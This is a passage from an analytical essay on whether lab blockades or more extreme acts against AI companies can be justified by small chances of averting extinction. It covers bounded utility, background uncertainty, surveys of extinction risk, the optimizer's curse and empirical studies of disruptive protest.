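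The obvious fix is to treat losses as a mirror image of gains, so that losing *N* lives scores −u(*N*). The chance of averting extinction and the chance of causing it then carry equal weight again. A blockade is worth its ordinary harm if its chance of averting extinction exceeds its chance of causing it by more than one in a trillion. Without a ceiling, a difference of one in a billion billion was enough. The new threshold is less extreme, but it is still far too small a difference for any study of protest to detect.

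A floor creates its own problem, because losses near it hardly get any worse. Under the mirrored function, a person would accept a 32% chance of losing all 10¹⁶ lives to avoid the certain death of 4 billion people. The gamble loses 800,000 times as many lives in expectation. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors will object, including many of the people who worry most about AI.

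### Uncertainty about everything else

Putting a ceiling on value may lead to very different conclusions about long shots than using plain expected value. Tarsney argues that the choice often makes little difference in practice, because nobody knows how much value the rest of the universe contains.

His argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's Egyptian argument. In one of his examples, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates, even though it pays less on heads, because both give the same chance of winning at least $1 and only the second can win $2. A person with bounded utility accepts stochastic dominance as long as better outcomes always have higher utility, and so do most people who reject expected utility theory altogether.

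Suppose you can either do nothing or toss a coin that will save two people if it lands heads and kill one if it lands tails. Considered alone, neither option dominates the other, because tossing the coin gives a better chance of saving someone and doing nothing gives a better chance that nobody dies.

But if we care about the total value of the world, we should add what the toss does to everything it doesn't affect, such as past lives and distant civilisations. Tarsney calls our ignorance of that amount background uncertainty. Pick any target for the total:

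- The toss helps if the background falls short of the target by no more than two lives and the coin lands heads.
- It hurts if the background meets the target with less than one life to spare and the coin lands tails.

If our uncertainty about the background spans billions of lives, the background is about as likely to land in any one-life stretch as in the next. Because the stretch where the toss helps is twice as long as the stretch where it hurts, the toss makes the world more likely to reach the target. The same is true of every other target, so the toss now dominates doing nothing, and even a very cautious person has to prefer it.

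Even a little uncertainty about the background can bring stochastic dominance close to expected value. In Tarsney's example, an agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero in either direction. The agent is offered a gamble with a 50% chance of killing one person and some smaller chance of saving two. By expected value, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of saving two is above 25%. Stochastic dominance requires taking it if that chance is above about 25.2%.

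The agreement doesn't hold when the chance of success is very small. If the gamble might save 2,000 people instead of two, expected value favours it at any chance above 1 in 4,000, but the gamble doesn't become dominant until the chance reaches about 1 in 330. Between those odds, she may accept or refuse it.

Tarsney uses a story to explain how ignorance of distant galaxies could settle what to do here. Methuselah, the only conscious being in his universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that, after he chooses, a box will add or subtract a random number of years, quite possibly more than 10,000. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years. For any number of years he picks, the gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least that many, so he has no reason left to play safe.

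*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result in economics. It shows that, under plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice can combine caution about small gambles, respect for stochastic dominance, and attention to the background risk. A person who counts only the difference her own act makes can stay cautious by ignoring background risk. But she may then choose an option that makes the world less likely to reach any given level of value, which is a serious objection to putting a ceiling on value in this way.

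### Where the agreement runs out

Tarsney's result requires that the value of the act and the background value add together, and that the background value be independent of the act and its outcome. Uncertainty about the background value must also be wide compared with the stakes, and its tails must be large, meaning that the probability of extreme values doesn't fall too quickly.

The last two are easier to meet than they sound. Nobody knows how large the universe is beyond the part we can observe, how many beings live in it, or whether their lives are good on average. Tarsney adds that if a person gives any credence to a distribution with large tails, her overall uncertainty has large tails too. He says much less about a universe with infinitely many inhabitants, where it isn't clear how to add up value.

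Even under these conditions, stochastic dominance doesn't require anyone to take a long shot if its chance of success is small enough. Tarsney compares saving one life for certain with a small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The long shot becomes dominant when its chance of success exceeds roughly one divided by the width of the background uncertainty, measured as the range containing the middle half of the probability. He takes a billion lives as a conservative width, which puts the threshold at about one in a billion. At a probability like 10⁻³⁰, stochastic dominance still permits saving the one life, even with 10⁵² lives at stake.

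Once the reward is much larger than the width of the background uncertainty, making it larger still hardly matters. In one of Tarsney's calculations, where that width is on the scale of 1,000 units of value, even a 1% chance of an infinite reward has to be preferred only to sure payoffs of up to about 10. Background uncertainty therefore works rather like a ceiling of about 1,000 on the reward's value. This partly answers the complaint that the height of a ceiling is arbitrary. People may set their ceiling higher than the width of their uncertainty, but they can't act as if it were much lower without choosing dominated options.

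### Does this apply to protest?

Scaling Tarsney's threshold to the harms in the running example gives rough figures for when an act would dominate doing nothing:

| Width of background uncertainty | Blockade (costs 0.01) | Far more harmful act (costs 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| A billion lives | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a million |
| A trillion lives | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a billion |

If the width is a billion lives, a blockade with a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction and no chance of causing it easily meets its threshold. Even a cautious person who accepts the conditions would have to prefer the blockade to doing nothing, though she could still refuse the act that kills a thousand people, whatever the size of the future. If the width is more than a trillion, she could not refuse that act either. Tarsney thinks the true width is probably much more than a billion. Someone who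 adopted bounded utility as a safeguard against terrible acts might therefore lose that protection because she knows so little about other galaxies.

There are good reasons to doubt that the argument reaches that far. Tarsney's simple examples leave out moral constraints, such as a rule against killing. He allows people to add such considerations to the value of an act, and argues that only extreme views would give ordinary ones a weight near a billion lives. But deliberately killing a thousand people is not an ordinary consideration. If its wrongness counts as much as a million further deaths, the threshold for a width of a billion rises to about 1 in 1,000. And someone who believes that killing innocent people is absolutely forbidden isn't adding up values, so no amount of background uncertainty will change her mind.

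The independence assumption is also doubtful. If advanced AI tends to destroy the civilisations that build it, the rest of the universe may be mostly empty in the same futures where a protest could save humanity. What the protest can achieve would then be correlated with how much value exists elsewhere. Tarsney's theorems don't cover that case, and a cautious person might have more or less reason to protest, depending on the correlation.

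Background uncertainty never makes an option dominate an alternative with higher expected value. The argument therefore doesn't support a blockade that is more likely to cause extinction than to avert it, and a blockade that helps less than a lawful march can't dominate the march. A protester who relies on the argument still has to estimate her act's expected value.

### People now alive

A ceiling also does little against an argument based only on people alive today. With the ceiling at 10 billion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone now alive is worth 5.5 lives, which is still 550 times the expected harm of the blockade. A campaign with a 1 in 10,000 chance is worth about 550,000 lives, compared with 800,000 without the ceiling. Anyone who supported it at the higher figure would probably still support it at the lower one.

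The same is true of violence, if the attacker is confident enough. Counting only present lives, the act that kills a thousand people breaks even if its chance of preventing extinction is one in 8 million without the ceiling, or one in 5.5 million with it. An attacker who put that chance at one in a million would still calculate an expected benefit worth about 5,500 lives. Changing that result would require lowering the ceiling to about a billion lives, and saving half of humanity would then count 98% as much as saving all of it.

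## Estimates of extinction risk and of one protest's influence

The attacker made up his one-in-a-million figure, and the blockade's one-in-a-billion figure is made up too. Researchers have collected thousands of estimates of the baseline risk of extinction, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate the chance that a single act would prevent it. An act can't remove more risk than there is, so the baseline risk is at least an upper limit on that chance.

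### What researchers, forecasters and safety workers expect

The most quoted figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) reports that the survey team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023 and received 2,778 responses. A random 1,321 of the respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, the same as for a similar question in 2016. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

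A minority of very high answers raises the mean to 16.2%. An opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams presented this as the "one-in-six chance of doom" that the average researcher expects, although a typical researcher's answer was less than a third of that. The mean may still be the right input for an expected value calculation. If one expert says 30%, another says 0%, and you have no idea which to trust, your own estimate should be about 15%.

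These answers are three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest large survey, from May and June 2026. The institute's panel includes experts from computer science, economics, industry and think tanks, 277 of them in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and several dozen superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

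| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 10% |
| 59 leaders in work on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |

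None of these is an estimate of extinction alone. The forecasting panel's figure includes catastrophes that kill a billion people, and Grace's includes futures in which machines permanently control everyone. She concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of her respondents' 5%. Multiplying such a figure by 8 billion deaths therefore overstates the expected loss, perhaps by a lot. Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, and its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030.

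The 59 leaders were attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People at AI companies have given similar figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

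Trained forecasters think the worst case is much less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Superforecasters still think smaller AI disasters are likely. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the median expert's 62%.

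Some of the gap comes from who ends up in each group. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people who decide AI will soon kill everyone get jobs trying to prevent it, while people who decide it will merely automate software engineering do something else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found the same effect in an audience at Harvard, whose median answer to a question adapted from Grace's was between 40% and 60% before the event began. Selection can also push estimates down. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. But Grace's respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so neither effect accounts for that figure.

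### From the baseline risk to one blockade

There seems to be no published estimate of the chance that one protest averts extinction. The closest figures are for donations and careers, such as Kosonen's 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 donation. In an online discussion of whether AI safety work is Pascalian, one participant cited a model to argue that almost anyone doing this work lowers the risk by at most about 50 in a million. Spread over 10,000 working days, that is at most about 5 in a billion per day. A protester who thinks a day protesting at a lab achieves as much as a day of safety research could use this figure, but she would have no evidence that the two are equally effective.

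She could instead build the estimate from its parts:

**chance of averting = baseline risk × chance that a policy would prevent extinction × chance that the act decides whether the policy is adopted**

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. The second is therefore the chance that the policy works in a future where extinction would otherwise happen, and AI may be unusually hard to control in such a future.

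Suppose the baseline risk of extinction is 5%, and an international ban would have a 20% chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. Suppose also that 10,000 similar blockades together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of determining whether governments adopt the ban, and that each contributes equally. One blockade then has a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive. The chance that it prevents extinction is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. These assumptions are illustrative, and only the 5% is close to a survey estimate.

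| Change to the assumptions | Chance of averting | Present lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Baseline risk ten times lower (0.5%) | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| Baseline risk ten times higher (50%) | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Ban ten times less likely to work (2%) | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| Ban certain to work (100%) | 1 in 200 million | 40 |
| Blockade ten times less likely to be decisive | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
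| Blockade ten times more likely to be decisive | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| All three at their low values | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |
| All three at their high values | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |

At the low values, the blockade's expected benefit is smaller than its expected harm of a hundredth of a life, while at the high values an act with the same chance of success would be worth a thousand deaths. Neither calculation counts future people, and it would be unsurprising if any of the three inputs were off by a factor of ten.

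A different baseline risk, or p(doom), can raise this estimate at most twentyfold, because the risk can't exceed 100%. It can lower the estimate much further, since *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. The chance that a blockade is decisive could easily be a thousand times higher or lower than one in 10 million, but people who argue about AI risk spend far less time on it than on p(doom).

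The 2026 forecasts help a little in estimating the second factor. If a policy cut the risk from 10% to 2% by turning rapid progress into slow progress, it would remove four-fifths of the risk rather than the one-fifth assumed above. But progress may turn out slow because advanced AI is hard to build, and a law that slows companies wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk as much.

The same survey doesn't supply the third factor, which depends on how much one blockade would change the probability of a restriction. The survey estimates only the probability itself. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. If governments are going to act anyway, the blockade adds nothing, and they can act for reasons of their own. Two days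 after the survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. A company that can't release a system may also still train it and use it internally to build the next one.

### Small numbers or made-up numbers?

Sceptics who call worries about AI Pascalian often don't care whether the probability is 10% or one in a billion. According to one contributor to an online discussion of the charge, they object to political action based on subjective beliefs alone. Pascal's wager doesn't require anyone to examine the evidence for God, because the argument works for any probability above zero. Telling these sceptics that 10% is a large number, or that famous scientists agree with it, doesn't answer their objection, because they want to know what the 10% is based on.

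There are good reasons to question survey estimates of extinction risk. In 2023, some of Grace's respondents estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' *inability to control* advanced AI. Their median was 10%. The median for the same outcome caused by AI in any way was only 5%, even though this broader outcome must be at least as likely. Grace also discusses an experiment by other researchers in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

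Grace replies that this result has appeared only once, and that people whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to round it to 5%. People who have thought a lot about the subject also give answers at least as high as those who haven't. These points are a fair defence of 5% as a report of what researchers believe, but a much weaker defence of it as a forecast, and Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

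Agreement between estimates doesn't show that they are grounded either. Kauk asked 241 language models Grace's question, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. About a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models were probably repeating a rough average of what people had written, so a campaigner who cited their agreement as new evidence would be counting the same guesses twice.

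The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. It treated the answers as a guide to how they perceive risk, not as predictions. The centre reports that extinction was not their main worry. This is compatible with a median of 5%, since a person can think extinction fairly possible and still worry more about something they expect to see next year.

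Grace's best reply to the sceptics is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that lets companies build more powerful systems is betting that the danger is small enough to accept, even if no official estimates it. This seems right for governments, because permitting a technology and restricting it are both decisions, and neither has a track record.

It helps the protester less. Her least certain estimate is the chance that her act is decisive, and no one has surveyed thousands of experts about that. Staying at home is also a choice, and a harmful one if the blockade would have helped. But she can't judge which choice is worse from an estimate that could be one in 2 million or one in a trillion, and she can decide whether to block a door on other grounds, such as whether it is fair to the people inside. The worse the act, the less sense it makes for her to override those grounds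 because of an invented number.

### Why the highest estimates are too high

Estimates that are as likely to be too low as too high can still mislead people who act on the highest ones. Suppose organisers are choosing between ten blockades, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction. Their errors are independent, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that they estimate at least one blockade's chance at one in 100 million. If they pick the blockade with the highest estimate, its true chance will almost certainly be a tenth of what they think.

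This is the optimizer's curse, which *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* raises as an objection to attempts to influence the far future that have a tiny chance of success. The weaker the evidence, the larger the errors in the estimates, and the further the option that looks best will tend to fall short of expectations. The curse also affects who protests. If a thousand people estimate what a blockade would achieve, those who overestimate it most are the most likely to turn up.

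The usual remedy is to pull an estimate towards a prior, meaning what you would have believed about acts of this kind before looking at this one. The weaker the evidence, the stronger the pull. For tiny probabilities it is easiest to work in powers of ten:

1. Suppose acts of this kind typically have a one-in-a-trillion chance (10⁻¹²) of averting extinction, and about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of ten of that.
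2. A protester estimates that her blockade has a one-in-a-billion chance (10⁻⁹), but estimates like hers are typically wrong by a factor of 100.
3. Her error is twice as wide as the prior when measured in powers of ten. If both follow a bell curve, the weights depend on the squares of the widths, so the prior gets four-fifths of the weight and her estimate one-fifth.
4. The corrected exponent is −12 + 3/5 = −11.4, which is about 4 in a trillion.

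An expected value calculation uses the average of the remaining possibilities, and the small chance of a much higher figure raises that average to about 33 in a trillion. This is still only a thirtieth of her original figure. A bolder guess would have made little difference. If she had claimed one in a million on equally weak evidence, the corrected figure would have been only four times higher.

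The correction helps less than it seems to when the stakes are astronomical. With a 33-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, the blockade saves about 0.27 present lives in expectation, which still exceeds its harm. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected number saved is about 330,000. A critic could instead apply the prior to the whole expected value, starting from the fact that ordinary acts rarely save even one life. This would shrink an estimate of 10 million lives far more. But a prior strict enough to do this reliably has much the same effect as Hanson's leverage penalty and faces the same objection.

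The prior also has to account for harm. If blockades are as likely to bring extinction closer as to prevent it, their typical net effect is zero, and weak evidence should leave the estimate close to zero. As with the mugger, though, even an estimate close to zero may yield a large expected value when the stakes are this high.

### Is a 1% risk already intolerable?

A simpler case for stopping AI development needs none of this. In another online exchange, a supporter of a pause argued that no other industry would be allowed to impose a 1% chance of killing everyone as collateral damage, so backing a pause should be an easy decision. The supporter considered 1% a very conservative estimate, and said that anyone who disagreed about the pause should, for consistency, favor dismantling nearly all industrial regulation.

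Counting only people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives. If the risk is spread over ten years, each person's annual risk of death is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the level Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats as broadly acceptable. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* compares AI with other technologies. It argues that people developing malaria vaccines or new batteries would be baffled to hear that their work might kill everyone on Earth, and that the engineers who do say this about their work are in nuclear weapons and bioengineering, which ought to be carefully regulated.

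The critic in the exchange replied that industrial regulations are based on statistics about actual harms, whereas the 1% is a subjective guess. The critic added that a 1% risk is also plausible for climate change or a pandemic if global catastrophes short of extinction count, yet very few people, even among environmentalists, want to halt all industry immediately. The supporter answered that disastrous warming can be prevented without halting all industry, but that preventing an AI system nobody can control requires halting the most advanced AI work.

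The critic is right about how regulators usually work, but it would be odd to wait for statistics on extinction. The climate comparison does show that a 1% risk doesn't settle which remedy is best. That depends on how much of the risk a pause would remove and what harm it would do. Suppose a pause cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%. It would save 8 million people alive today in expectation, but if it delayed medical advances that would have saved 10 million, it would do more harm than good. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth.

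*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI.

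So one can make a respectable case for a pause without appealing to 10¹⁶ future lives, but that case doesn't show that blocking a door makes a pause more likely. The critic thought militant advocacy might make one less likely, because if the alarm proved premature, campaigners would lose credibility and fewer people would listen when dangerous systems did arrive. The supporter was happy to accept that loss of credibility, but if the critic is right, it would also affect people other than the campaigners.

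## Studies of whether disruptive protest helps or backfires

Researchers can test whether campaigners lose credibility by disrupting companies. If a blockade turns people against AI regulation, it may be more likely to cause extinction than to avert it. There seems to be no published study of how protests against AI companies affect public opinion or policy, so most of the evidence comes from other movements.

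### Violent and nonviolent protest

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a news article about a protest and ask how much they support the protesters. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 results from 4,598 people and found that nonviolent movements attracted more support than violent ones, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). If support follows a bell curve, about 60% of people who read about a nonviolent movement would support it more than the average reader supports a violent one, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

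The 0.25 measures the effect of nonviolent protest relative to violent protest, though people online sometimes cite it as the effect of nonviolence alone. In experiments with a control group, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help a movement by 0.17, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09), and violence changed it by −0.03, which is close to zero. An online summary of the paper gives −0.04 for violence, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. These experiments support the claim that nonviolence wins more help than violence, but they don't show that violence reduces a movement's support below what it would otherwise have been.

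Orazani and colleagues also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias. In an online discussion of violence against AI companies, one critic argued that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works, and no reviewer wants to approve one. The critic added that a successful violent movement intimidates people into not calling it violent, and that experiments with news articles can't capture this effect.

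Orazani and colleagues would count a blockade of a lab as nonviolent. They put road-blocking and the peaceful occupation of buildings in the same category as voting and signing petitions, because none of these aims to hurt opponents or damage their property. Their average therefore doesn't show whether a protester would do better to block a door or collect signatures.

People seem to object to violence on moral grounds, not only because they expect it to fail. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Nonviolent tactics strongly increased support relative to violent ones, mainly because people thought nonviolence was morally right. An attacker who convinced the public that his method was effective would still face most of that objection.

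Orazani, Wohl and Leidner found, in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, that people were more willing to support a movement's violence if it had tried nonviolence first. They ran three experiments with about 450 people each, using invented movements in Bhutan and the United Kingdom. Trying nonviolence first made violence less unpopular, but that doesn't mean violence would help the movement.

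### Nonviolent disruption

Experiments on blockades and similar tactics often find that people come to dislike the protesters but pay more attention to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less. The Week's *Just Stop Oil* calls the choice between a moderate protest that people ignore and a disruptive one that they resent the "activist's dilemma". The article, by a researcher who had run several experiments, concludes that disliking protesters doesn't reduce support for what they want.

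That conclusion may be too generous when protesters want something specific. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt. Some participants read a news article about either a Danish motorway blockade or the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. They were 10 to 19% more likely than the control group to name climate change as a major issue, but their views of the activists' demands became more negative. The Danish protesters opposed new motorways, but people who read about the blockade became more likely to support new motorways.

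Vandeweerdt stresses that the gain in attention was much larger than the backlash, and that even large peaceful marches struggle to get any coverage. But if AI protests work the same way, blocking a lab's entrance to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement would make more people worry about AI and fewer support the ban.

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) gives preliminary results from a larger trial. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, with more widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

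| Measure | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top problem | 13% | +13% |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3% |
| Identifies as an environmentalist | 54% | −5% |
| Concern about climate change | not given | no measurable change |

The post doesn't specify whether the changes are percentage points, but it reports a gain in support for policy where the earlier experiment found a loss. One possible reason is that the trial measured support for broad policies, such as phasing out new petrol and diesel cars, whereas the earlier experiment measured support for the protesters' own demands. The researchers leaned towards thinking the activism had helped overall. Of twelve colleagues they polled, six agreed that the gain in policy support mattered more than the loss of environmentalists, one disagreed, and five thought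 it too uncertain to judge.

*Disrupting the "wrong" target?*, a preprint on climate protest, reports that people see tactics as immoral and unjust when they affect someone who doesn't deserve it, and support the activists less as a result. This suggests that blocking an AI company's door would lose less support than blocking a motorway.

Young and Thomas-Walters (2024), in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong*, argue that the focus should be on whether a tactic disrupts the people who make the decisions, rather than on how the public reacts. A lab blockade does target the company making the decisions, but blocking its front entrance for a morning may barely disrupt its work.

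### Radical groups and moderate ones

A disruptive group can lose support and still help its cause if it makes other groups look reasonable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, tested it in two experiments by showing people fake newspaper articles about protests. One experiment, with 485 people in Britain, involved a campaign over sustainable catering at a university, and the other, with 455 people in the United States, involved a campaign against fracking. The paper reports that the contrast with a radical group made readers feel more similar to the moderates and support them more, while the radicals lost support. The American evidence was weaker. One expected effect was not statistically significant, possibly because the sample was too small.

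A similar pattern appeared outside the laboratory. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25, London's orbital motorway. *Radical tactics can increase support* reports that the blockade increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, although there were some signs of polarisation.

If AI protest works this way, a blockade by Stop AI might help Pause AI, which rejects illegal tactics. But the post on Just Stop Oil suggests the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can tell the factions apart. Most people have probably heard of Friends of the Earth, but far fewer could explain how Stop AI differs from Pause AI, since both groups are small and have similar names.

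The experiments may also overstate how much radical protest helps. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, points out that earlier research found the effect using neutral descriptions of what activists did, whereas real coverage often judges them or is openly biased.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how radical protest could help or harm the AI safety movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told the outlet that a radical group can draw attention to a topic so that "all boats rise", or can tarnish everyone, particularly if it turns violent. Her example of a radical group helping is Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular. The group declared that it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and more moderate groups later won policy changes. The researcher Anton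 Leicht fears that in AI, serious organisations will suffer from their association with "perceived crackpot protesters".

### Surveys around real protests

Surveys of the public during a campaign can measure effects that build over weeks, which an experiment with one article would miss. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) followed 832 people through the 2019 protests of Extinction Rebellion, a group that blocked roads and bridges to demand action on climate change. Public concern about the environment rose, and Kenward and Brick think the protests probably caused part of the rise.

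To check, they recruited another 1,441 people and showed some of them news coverage. The effect depended on the source, and protesters don't choose which outlets cover them. A BBC report and the activists' own social media posts raised support for activism, while a *Daily Mail* report lowered it. This helps explain why opinion about activism became slightly more polarised even though overall support didn't fall.

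*Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* used three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each. Support for climate policies did not fall. The share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, an increase equivalent to about 1.7 million people. A change that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Surveys like these also can't separate the effect of a protest from the effects of other news that month.

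Animal rights protest has produced less encouraging results. Rogers, Özden and colleagues surveyed people before and after the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race. People who became more aware of the group thought more about animal welfare but agreed less that society's relationship with animals is broken. The protest's negative effects appeared only among people who already held quite unfavourable views. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* cites later research that found the backlash doesn't last. The attention activists win may also fade.

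### Rain, elections and riots

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where their cause is already popular. But unexpected rain keeps people at home in some places and not in others, so researchers can compare what happens afterwards almost as if the protests had been assigned at random. *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews five studies that use this method.

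The strongest studies concern peaceful protests. In places where it rained on the conservative Tea Party's rallies in April 2009, Republicans' share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections was about 1 percentage point lower. Each additional protester brought Republicans an estimated 12.6 votes. When the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on 627 other dates, almost none gave as large an effect. Another study found that rain on the first Earth Day, in 1970, predicted more birth defects about ten years later. The likely explanation is that demonstrations led to stronger environmental protection and so to less pollution.

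A third study attributed a shift in votes to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, but it failed the same kind of check. Rain should have had no effect on votes in the nine comparison periods but appeared to have one in six of them, so Dickens left the study out of the combined estimate.

For violent protest, the sign changes. One of the five studies found that violent protests in the 1960s civil rights era significantly reduced support for the protesters' side. Dickens rates that evidence as medium quality. If we treat peaceful and violent protests as a single category, Dickens's model gives roughly a 20% chance that a protest has a negative effect. For the effect of peaceful protest on vote share, the chance is 0.2%, though Dickens warns against taking such precise numbers too seriously. (Dickens donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and admits to hoping that protests work.)

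The five studies examined large rallies, most of them lawful, and none covered a small group blocking a company's door. They therefore mainly strengthen the case for a march, the chief alternative to a blockade. Expected value theory recommends only the best available act, so a protester who takes this evidence seriously has to explain why she isn't organising a march instead.

Studies that compare whole campaigns also suggest that nonviolence works better. Orazani and colleagues cite Chenoweth and Stephan's finding that, when regimes cracked down, twentieth-century nonviolent movements were six times as likely as violent ones to reach their goals. But some movements turn to violence because they face a brutal government and have little chance of winning by any method, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Most of these campaigns also aimed to bring down a government or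 drive out an occupier rather than slow down an industry.

The evidence on violence within a single movement is also inconclusive, according to *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024). Violence brings media attention and can make peaceful protesters look better by contrast, but it also raises fears of instability.

### Protests against AI

*Go Mobilize* studied European protests against genetically modified crops as a model for AI campaigns, because there was no significant research on AI protest itself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) has since collected cases involving AI, including a revolt by Google's staff over Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. After the revolt, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. The paper also covers a campaign against a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri.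 The campaign effectively ended the project in October 2024, when the town's aldermen removed data centres from the permitted uses of land.

In both cases, the campaigners had leverage over a particular decision. Google needed its engineers, and the aldermen controlled the land. Guido Reichstadter had no such leverage when he went on hunger strike against Anthropic, living on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Another activist began a similar protest outside Google DeepMind's office in London. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that several outlets covered the protests, but neither company responded.

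A collection of cases can't show how often protest works, because nobody has counted the protests that failed unnoticed. Stopping one data centre also does little to prevent extinction if the company can build it elsewhere.

In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), so protesters have fewer people left to persuade of that. A blockade might still help by making those who already agree care more about the issue, but if the Danish result applies, it could also put some of them off the protesters' remedy.

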